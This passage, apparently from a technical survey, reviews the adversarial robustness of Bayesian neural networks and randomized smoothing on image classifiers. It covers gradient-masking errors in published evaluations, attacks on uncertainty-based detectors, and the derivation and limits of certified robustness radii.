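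Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that the posterior produces this cancellation automatically if the network is wide enough and the training data are unlimited. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every network in the posterior reaches zero loss on the whole surface, so all of them agree there.
2. The loss does not change along the surface, so any remaining gradient points away from it.
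3. For every network with a given gradient away from the surface, another network has the same answers on the surface and the opposite gradient.
4. If the prior favours neither, both networks get the same posterior probability because they fit the data equally well, and their gradients cancel.

They conclude that in this limit the averaged network is immune to gradient-based attacks, although every sampled network may be vulnerable. They don't expect all randomness to work this way. Bootstrapping, for example, trains each network on a different random resample of the data, which makes the networks differ along the surface, where there is nothing to cancel.

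In the fourth step, opposite slopes cancel only if they have equal posterior probability. If networks with slope 3 had two thirds of the posterior probability and networks with slope −3 had one third, the average slope would be 1. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier result as grounds for a conjecture, which it then proves under narrower assumptions.

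Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide network with Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its average prediction is a weighted sum over the training points $x_i$:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. In the simplest case it depends only on their dot product, $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$, and the slope of the average prediction in a direction $v$ is

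$$\sum_i c_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$$

Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data manifold is a linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. If $v$ is perpendicular to it, $v\cdot x_i$ is zero for every training point and the whole sum vanishes. The kernels of common wide networks give the same result. This part of the proof works with any amount of data, and only the slope along the surface requires the network to have learned the right answers everywhere. (The theorems concern the slope of the output. At a point where squared error is exactly zero, the loss has zero gradient for each network separately, so there is nothing left to cancel.)

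Bortolussi and colleagues checked the prediction on a toy problem with two inputs, where all the data lay on one line. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but which is too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights. With 16 hidden neurons, the average slope away from the line was 0.056 for the Bayesian network and 0.434 for an ordinary one. With 512 neurons, the slopes fell to 0.013 and 0.123.

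### The first attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues then attacked Bayesian networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They let each pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the gradient over 250 draws of the weights. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives accuracy on 500 pictures.

| Data and inference method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
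|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes reduced accuracy more than PGD did. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished and gave the attacks no guidance. But this result is also a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The random changes stay within the same limit as PGD, so the true robust accuracy in the first row can't be higher than 85.0%, and the 97.0% must be an overestimate.

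The 2022 paper adds a comparison with ordinary networks. On MNIST with the same limit of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. Bortolussi and colleagues found the same ranking with ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, and the theory predicts that this gradient is close to zero, so ZOO is not an independent check.

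### Disagreement as an alarm

Researchers had already tried to use a network's uncertainty to detect attacks. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where nothing constrains the sampled networks to make the same prediction.

They measure disagreement by mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, because total entropy causes false alarms. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy even if nobody has tampered with it. To compare the two measures, they blended pairs of MNIST digits pixel by pixel, which gives pictures that resemble no digit. They also blended pairs in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures, which gives plausible digits between the two originals. Entropy was high for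 both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked clearly only for the pixel blends.

Smith and Gal also identified a weakness of mutual information, which is that it can never exceed the total entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident also removes the disagreement. With two classes and an averaged probability of 0.99 for the wrong one, the total entropy is 0.08 bits out of a possible 1, and the mutual information can be no higher. Most attacks push the prediction toward high confidence anyway.

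They tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet with Monte Carlo dropout before its last layer and 20 passes per picture. The detector had to separate adversarial examples from unaltered and randomly noisy pictures. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 for many-step attacks, but only 0.53 to 0.56 for a one-step attack, which is close to guessing. The entropy of the averaged prediction scored 0.05 to 0.07 on the many-step attacks, which means the network was nearly always more certain about the adversarial examples than about the harmless pictures.

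Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They found regions far from the training data where the dropout network confidently classified meaningless images, such as a shape it labelled a 2, and blamed the crude approximation of the posterior. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these regions. They also wrote that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but their attacks with many steps succeeded more often with dropout, changing the label in 90 to 92% of cases with it on and 74 to 76% with it off.

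Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic result in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They used a Gaussian process classifier as a smooth substitute for a Bayesian neural network and found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the answer is wrong.

### Errors in the evidence

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind these claims and found mistakes that weakened the attacks or made the detector look better than it was. One mistake appeared in every paper whose code they examined. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax. Standard attack software is written for logits and applies the softmax again. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.085. The loss therefore ranges only from 1.46 for a fully confident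 correct prediction to 2.46 for a fully confident wrong one.

The code of Carbone and colleagues and of Bortolussi and colleagues had two further problems. It averaged the gradients of individual draws instead of attacking the averaged prediction, and the networks' logits were so large that numerical overflow made the gradient exactly zero for a large share of the pictures. To avoid the zero gradients, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 when computing the attack, then tested the resulting pictures on the unchanged network.

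| MNIST network | PGD, as first reported | PGD, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. Carbone and colleagues used 15 steps and a limit of 0.1, whereas the corrected attack used 40 steps and, according to the appendix, the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. Some of the drop comes from letting the attacker change each pixel three times as much. The corrected figures show that these networks have almost no robustness at the usual limit, but not how much of the 97.0% would survive a correct attack at 0.1.

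The cats-and-dogs experiment had different faults. Smith and Gal's code left batch normalisation in training mode, where it rescales activations using averages from the current batch. Because the code processed harmless and adversarial pictures in separate batches, the detector could pick up differences between the batches. The code also clipped the noisy pictures' values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This erased most of their content and left them looking alike, and the dropout passes gave similar predictions for each one. Because these pictures counted as harmless, their low uncertainty made the detector look better than it was. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, detection was no better than guessing.

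They also re-examined a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a robustness penalty to Bayesian training. Its attack code computed the gradient on one randomly drawn network and used a step size thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 3.64% with the original code and 0.04% with the corrected code.

From these cases, Feng and colleagues draw seven rules for testing Bayesian networks:

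1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the losses.
2. Apply the softmax only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and other noise on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack and make sure they don't shrink to zero.
5. Raise the limit to see whether the model ever breaks. If it does not, attack a deterministic network with weights drawn from the posterior.
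6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack.
7. Attack everything the system relies on, including its uncertainty.

### New tests at the customary limits

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods. Besides Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo dropout, they used mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian, and function-space variational inference, a recent method that works with the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker knew the model and averaged the predictions of ten posterior draws at every step. The final prediction was the average over 100 draws. The perturbation limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

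| Network | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, small network, deterministic | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network, deterministic | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
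| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, mean-field | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, function-space | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, deterministic | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under PGD, none of the Bayesian networks has a meaningful advantage over the deterministic one. In the FGSM column, function-space inference achieves almost twice the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18, so this weaker attack alone could have suggested that the Bayesian approach was more robust. PGD eliminated that advantage with ten draws per step and without AutoAttack's additional methods.

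These limits are large enough for attacks to defeat any undefended network, so a small Bayesian advantage might appear only at lower limits. Feng and colleagues also tested lower limits, where accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, and found no marked Bayesian advantage. They also cite a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, who saw no difference in robustness between networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and deterministic networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

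### Attacking the uncertainty as well

A detector could still be useful when the classifier fails, provided that the failures look uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this with a two-stage attack they call PGD+. It uses 40 steps to make the classifier wrong, then another 40 from the resulting image to lower the prediction's uncertainty, staying within the same limit around the original. PGD+ worked better than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted mix of both goals.

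They measured detection on a test set in which half the pictures were adversarial. The system rejects the pictures it is most uncertain about, and its score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the classifier is right on every unaltered picture and wrong on every adversarial one, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects the unaltered pictures first scores 12.5%.

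| Inference method, under PGD+ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 41.3% | too slow to train |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field variational | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Nearly all of these scores are far below 50%, so the detectors mostly rejected genuine pictures and accepted adversarial ones. Even plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, caused this, with scores between 19.8% and 22.9% on CIFAR-10. That fits Smith and Gal's point that attacks on the label tend to produce confident predictions. FGSM did not have this effect, which helps explain why early tests with one-step attacks looked promising.

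Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a partial exception. Its network misclassified almost every adversarial digit, but its score of 60.2% means that it still tended to be more uncertain about those digits than about genuine ones. On Fashion-MNIST the score was below 50%, though well above the other methods' scores. A better approximation of the posterior therefore seems to make the uncertainty harder to manipulate. The network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open how a larger one would behave, because training one this way requires a supercomputer.

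They also attacked a more common use of Bayesian uncertainty, detecting images that don't belong to the task. A digit classifier, for example, should be uncertain about a photograph of a shoe. Without an attack, the four methods scored about 84% at separating digits from clothing. When the attacker altered only the clothing images to make the methods certain about them, the score fell to 47.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and to between 15 and 20% for the others. The system then rejected the unaltered digits in favour of the clothing.

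### What the theorem leaves open

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute only the experiments that seemed to support it. The theorem can be true even if those experiments don't support it, because it describes a limit, and a trained network can be far enough from that limit for attacks to work. Carbone and colleagues admit that there is no rigorous way to measure this distance.

FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient guides them as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Carbone and colleagues mention this problem. In a finite network, averaging over the weights cancels most of the gradient away from the data surface, but what remains may still point the attacker in the right direction.

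The theorem also covers only the slope at points on the surface. PGD usually starts from a randomly shifted picture, which is already off the surface, and Bortolussi and colleagues' own plots show nonzero slopes there. In the two-value example, suppose the average prediction were $u-40v^2$. Its slope in $v$ is zero at every real picture, as the theorem requires. But with $u=0.2$, moving $v$ to 0.1 lowers the output to −0.2 and changes the class. At $v=0.01$ the slope is −0.8, so an attack that starts there can follow it. Adversarial examples can therefore exist nearby even where the theorem holds exactly.

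Other assumptions are hard to meet in practice. One is that the data lie in a linear subspace, which contains the sum of any two of its members, but adding an image of a 3 to an image of a 7 does not produce an image of a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because many kernels give weight only to nearby training points. Variational methods also tend to make the posterior too narrow, which leaves fewer opposing slopes to cancel.

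The choice of prior also matters. Carbone and colleagues rely on a wide, uninformative prior. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts found in 2021 that, for a small network with variational inference, a narrow prior gave better robustness but a worse fit to the data than a wide one. This is the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which the theory had suggested would disappear.

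### Adversarial training for Bayesian networks

Bayesian inference may give no protection by itself, but it can be combined with adversarial training. Liu, Li and colleagues did this in 2018 with Adv-BNN, which has random weights and learns their distribution from adversarial examples generated during training. They hoped the random weights would help adversarial training find a more robust solution. Feng and colleagues report that when Zimmermann retested Adv-BNN in 2019 with gradients averaged over draws of the weights, its robustness fell significantly. They consider it unclear whether the random weights contribute to the remaining robustness, since adversarial training alone would also produce some.

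Doan and colleagues observed in 2022 that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse, so that all the sampled networks are nearly the same. They added a term to the objective to prevent this.

Feng and colleagues object to both methods on theoretical grounds. Variational inference approximates the posterior because its objective contains the probability of the actual training data. If adversarial examples replace those data, the resulting distribution no longer approximates the original model's posterior. The network may well be more robust, but the spread of its weights no longer represents the uncertainty that the data leave about them.

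Wicker and colleagues (2021) aimed for certified robustness, a mathematical bound on the effect of any permitted change, rather than a record of failed attacks. They too change the variational objective, so Feng and colleagues make the same objection. Their measured results also had the same errors. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on Fashion-MNIST, their code gave a robust accuracy of 40% at a limit of 0.1, where Feng and colleagues would expect around 6% from a correct attack. But a mistake in the attack code does not invalidate a certificate, because computing the certificate involves no attack.

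*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) offers a different kind of guarantee for a much simpler model. It builds a posterior from the loss under attack, which has an exact formula in this setting, and derives PAC-Bayes upper bounds on the expected error for new data. In its experiments, which were mainly on linear regression, this robust posterior consistently resisted attacks better than the standard one. The bounds do not carry over to neural networks.

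### Uncertainty about the attacker

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, accept that Bayesian models are not inherently robust, citing Feng and colleagues as evidence. They propose treating the attacker's behaviour as another unknown, described by $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, the probability that an attacker facing a network with weights $\theta$ turns the picture $x$ into $x'$.

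One use of this distribution is during training. For each training picture, the method draws attacked versions and maximises

$$E_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i E_{x_i'}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior over the weights and $p$ the prior. This resembles adversarial training with a randomly varying attack, and ordinary adversarial training is the special case of one fixed attack and one fixed set of weights. It also partly answers the objection to Adv-BNN. Here the attack is part of the statistical model, so the method does approximate a genuine posterior, though for a model with the odd assumption that each training label depends on an attacked version of the picture.

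The other use is at prediction time, when the method treats every training picture as a possible original of the one it receives and weights each by the chance that the attacker would have turned it into the received picture. If this chance is 0.03 for one picture of a 7, 0.01 for one of a 1, and negligible for all others, the method gives "7" a probability of 0.75. An online version also gives more weight to sampled networks under which the received picture is more probable. Both versions need the whole training set at prediction time and a formula for the attacker's probabilities, which is rarely available for realistic attacks.

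Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with PGD of 50 steps and an $\ell_2$ limit of 2:

| Bayesian network | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| The same with random noise added to the attacks | 96% | 67% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Trained against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% |
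| Correction at prediction time, offline | 87% | 77% |
| Correction at prediction time, online | 89% | 81% |

The baseline in the second row is weak, because its training included only one-step attacks while the test attack used 50 steps. The mixture included PGD, so its 56-point advantage does not show that it would beat standard PGD training. The third row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of attack as the second and differs mainly in the added noise, which raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 67%. So randomness seems to help when it varies the examples a network trains on, at least when the training attack is weak.

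The two highest figures need more caution. The paper's main text describes no attack adapted to the correction step, and an attacker who knows about that step could look for pictures that make it fail. The paper's version of PGD+ is also a weaker test than the original, because its second stage raises uncertainty, whereas Feng and colleagues lowered it. Even the undefended network kept 53% accuracy under this version.

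The training-time defences also worked for predicting numbers. On a dataset of wine quality scores, PGD raised the typical error of the undefended network from 0.75 to 15.2. The error rose only from 0.79 to 0.90 when the network was trained against the learned attacker, but from 0.76 to 6.5 after adversarial training on one-step attacks.

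## The case for averaging over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on any attack, unlike the accuracies under PGD reported so far. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the same network, and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins by enough, a short calculation proves that no change to the image below a certain Euclidean length can alter the winner. Gradient masking cannot inflate this length because the calculation uses no gradients.

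### The first certificates

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from research on databases. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding noise to the answers it gives, so that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any answer. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds enough noise that for any two pictures $x$ and $x'$ within a chosen distance of each other, and any set $S$ of outputs,

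$$P(A(x)\in S)\le e^{\kappa}\,P(A(x')\in S)+\tau$$

where $A$ is the noisy network and $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are small constants. The same inequality holds for the average score of each class, so an attack can lower the leader's average and raise the runner-up's only by a limited amount. The leader is certain to stay ahead if its average exceeds $e^{2\kappa}$ times the runner-up's plus $(1+e^{\kappa})\tau$. With two classes and the values in their experiments ($\kappa=1$, $\tau=0.05$), this requires an average score of about 0.90.

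Lecuyer and colleagues used PixelDP to build the first certified network for ImageNet. It classified 68.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% without the defence, and its certified accuracy was 59% against changes of length up to 0.09. That limit is small, since moving a single colour value by 23 of its 255 steps would reach it.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the privacy inequality with an exact argument. Suppose the noise on every colour value has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then the same class wins for every change $\delta$ with

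$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability $p$. The formula groups all the other classes into one, so it works for any number of classes. With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. The PixelDP bound gives a radius of only about 0.20 for a probability of 0.9, even with the most favourable constants.

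To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst network that fits the known facts. Suppose the winning class is "cat". We know only that the network answers "cat" with probability $p$ when the noise is centred on the original picture. The attacker then moves the centre by $\delta$, which makes some noisy pictures more likely and others less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far a picture lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst network therefore answers "cat" exactly where this ratio is lowest, which is everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

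For this region to have probability $p$, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original picture. After a move of length $r$, the probability of "cat" is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than the distance to the boundary. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, a move of 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the votes, but a move of 0.7 could reduce its share to 45%. Every other network with the same $p$ does at least as well as this one.

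No larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone, because the worst network with that $p$ changes its answer just beyond it. A particular network may be robust far beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose vote is the same for every input, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary and the vote always matches the classifier's answer without noise, so adding noise measures the classifier's existing robustness without increasing it.

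The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues report that exact methods for deciding whether an adversarial example exists had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

### Training, voting and abstaining

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ by sampling:

1. Train the network on pictures with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$ that the vote will use.
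2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture to be certified, and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 new copies, count the votes for the candidate, and compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The first step, training with noise, matters because the noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 28, compared with certified radii of around 1. An ordinary network is not trained on images this noisy. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

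The third step needs many copies because the radius depends on the lower bound, not on the observed share of votes. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the bound is only 0.91 and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.67. With the same 99% agreement among 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 1.145. The number of copies also limits the largest possible radius, which is about 1.9 for 100,000 unanimous votes, where the bound is 0.99993. A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

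### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying without a certificate is much faster. An ImageNet prediction using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, although the system abstained on 12% of pictures. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can look for a change that makes the vote nearly even, so that the system often abstains.

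The loss of ordinary accuracy is a larger problem. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. At a radius of zero, it is just accuracy on unaltered pictures. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
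| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. The zeros occur because the number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. At $\sigma=0.25$, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The networks that achieved these results correctly classified 67% and 44% of unaltered images, respectively.

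The guarantee is also weak under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which most of the designs in earlier sections used. Shifting all $d$ input values by the same amount produces a change whose $\ell_2$ length is $\sqrt d$ times that amount, so a certified $\ell_2$ radius $R$ only guarantees protection against shifts of up to $R/\sqrt d$ per value. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 protects against shifts of about 3/255. Protecting against the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which at $\sigma=0.5$ requires $p$ to be at least 0.99975. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per picture, even a unanimous vote at that noise level protects against shifts of only about 1.3/255.

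Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's resolution in both width and height lets the designer double $\sigma$, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified radius then doubles, but so does $\sqrt d$, so the guarantee per colour value does not improve.

### Noise in hidden layers

Noise can also be added inside the network instead of to the picture. Lecuyer and colleagues usually add it after the first layer, and the guarantee still holds for the output because the later layers receive only the noisy values. A connection that bypasses the noise layer would break the guarantee. The designer then has to know the first layer's sensitivity, which is the most it can magnify a change to the picture. If a change of length 0.1 in the picture can become a change of length 0.3 in the features, the noise must be three times as large as it would be on the picture.

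In the learned-noise designs, training could scale up the features and so increase this sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the first layer during training to keep its sensitivity at or below one. They advise against placing the noise deeper, because the available bound is the product of the sensitivities of all the earlier layers and soon becomes too loose to be useful. For ImageNet, they put the noise in a small autoencoder in front of an existing classifier, so they could certify the combination without fully retraining the classifier.

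Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extend the theory to noise from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and Laplace distributions, at any layer. They bound the accuracy of a single noisy run, as Eustratiadis and colleagues do, and not the stability of a vote. For equal and independent Gaussian noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output distributions with and without the attack is at most

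$$D=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that the attack can cause at the noisy layer. No later layer can increase this divergence. The accuracy lost to any attack within the limit is then at most

$$1-e^{-D}\,E_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big]$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted class over the noise, computed with natural logarithms. If $\Delta=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, $D$ is 0.125. With an entropy of 0.1 on every picture, the bound allows a loss of 20 percentage points. But the formula still allows a loss of almost 10 points when $\Delta=0$ and there is no attack, so it is clearly loose.

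Pinot and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack that averaged over 80 draws of the noise, with a limit close to 8/255. Their noisiest Gaussian network was 58.7% accurate, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained one. The attack seems to have been weak, since the undefended network was still 38.4% accurate under 20-step PGD, which usually reduces the accuracy of such networks almost to zero. They acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results. Only their theoretical bound would hold against every attack.

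### Noise that differs between pixels

Noise of equal size everywhere hides the important parts of a picture as much as the background. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each colour value its own noise level. If the noise on value $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma s_i$, the vote cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

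The proof rescales each value so that the noise is equal across all of them, then applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 and an image has two values, with $s_1=0.5$ and $s_2=2$. The guarantee then covers changes of up to 0.5 to the first value alone, or up to 2 to the second alone. The protected region is an ellipse, and the ordinary $\ell_2$ radius is its shortest half-axis, 0.5. Extra noise on the background therefore enlarges the region without directly enlarging the radius.

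Hong and colleagues tried a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre, a pattern learned for the whole data set, and noise settings that a small network computes for each image. Judged by the $\ell_2$ radius, the fixed pattern made certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly worse, the learned pattern improved it modestly, and the per-image settings appeared to improve it enormously. The table compares these results with earlier figures that Hong and colleagues collected, including those of a denoising method. Cohen and colleagues' entries at different radii come from networks with different noise levels.

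| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 83% | 43% | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| Stronger of two denoising methods | 85% | 66% | 44% | 31% | 22% |
| Hong and colleagues, settings for each picture | 85% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 68% |

The last row does not show what a deployed defence would achieve. The proof assumes that the noise settings are computed from the unaltered picture and stay fixed while the attacker changes it. A defender under attack has only the altered picture and would compute different settings from it, producing a classifier that the certificate does not cover. Hong and colleagues discuss this problem in earlier methods and present fixing the settings after seeing the clean picture as the solution, but the defender does not have that picture.

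The settings can also reveal the answer. Besides the noise levels, the small network computes an offset for every colour value and adds it to all the noisy copies. If it recognised a cat in the clean picture, it could add an offset that makes "cat" obvious to the classifier, and the proof would treat that offset as fixed whatever the attacker did. The published figures are consistent with something like this. On MNIST, certified accuracy falls only from 99% at a radius of zero to 97% at 2.25, and Hong and colleagues observe large offsets.

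They also report 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, but this result has the same weakness. They list the method of Cohen and colleagues at 25% for that limit, yet their own $\ell_2$ table gives it 9% at a radius of 1.75, which is almost the same requirement. The figures for the denoising method are therefore a better guide to what smoothing can certify, if Hong and colleagues copied them correctly.

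### What the votes mean

In randomized smoothing, the designer injects the noise and sets its standard deviation $\sigma$ to trade accuracy against certified radius, so $\sigma$ does not estimate any uncertainty. At $\sigma=0.5$, it is half the full colour range, far more than the noise of any usable camera. The probability $p$ therefore measures only how stable the answer is under noise of the chosen size.

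A linear classifier shows how much $p$ depends on this choice. Suppose a picture lies 0.64 from the decision boundary. With $\sigma=0.25$ the winning class gets 99.5% of the votes, with $\sigma=0.5$ it gets 90%, and with $\sigma=1$ it gets 74%. The picture, the classifier and the certified radius are the same each time, so these percentages can't all be the probability that the answer is correct.

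The vote also ignores the network's confidence. A copy classified as "cat" with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%, so 51% confidence in "cat" on every copy still produces a unanimous vote. A network that answers "cat" to everything gets $p=1$ for every picture but is right only about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

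The vote over noisy copies is often stable but wrong. In a test on ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$ and 10,000 noisy copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues found that the system classified 69% of pictures correctly, abstained on 1% and got 30% wrong. The test's 0.1% failure probability covers only the risk that sampling picks a class other than the true winner of the vote.

A prediction's stability is still some evidence that it is correct. When Lecuyer and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 predictions with a certified radius above 0.05, a little over 60% of the pictures remained, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. An adversarially trained network that had to classify every picture was correct on 87.3%. A designer could use the radius to decide which pictures to pass to a person, but would need labelled data to learn how often predictions with a given radius are correct.

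The theorem concerns the average over all possible noise draws and does not assume that the noise is hidden from the attacker. Sampling is a practical way to estimate that average. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, found that reusing the same draws for every picture did not reduce the measured robustness of smoothing.

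## The case against randomness as a defence

A white-box attacker who knows how a stochastic network's noise is distributed can average it away. The network's average prediction,

$$F(x)=E_\theta\big[f(x,\theta)\big]$$

is an ordinary deterministic function of the picture, and the attacker can estimate it as accurately as the defender can. Critics of random defences conclude that noise can help only by making $F$ itself harder to fool. Keeping the draws secret should add nothing.

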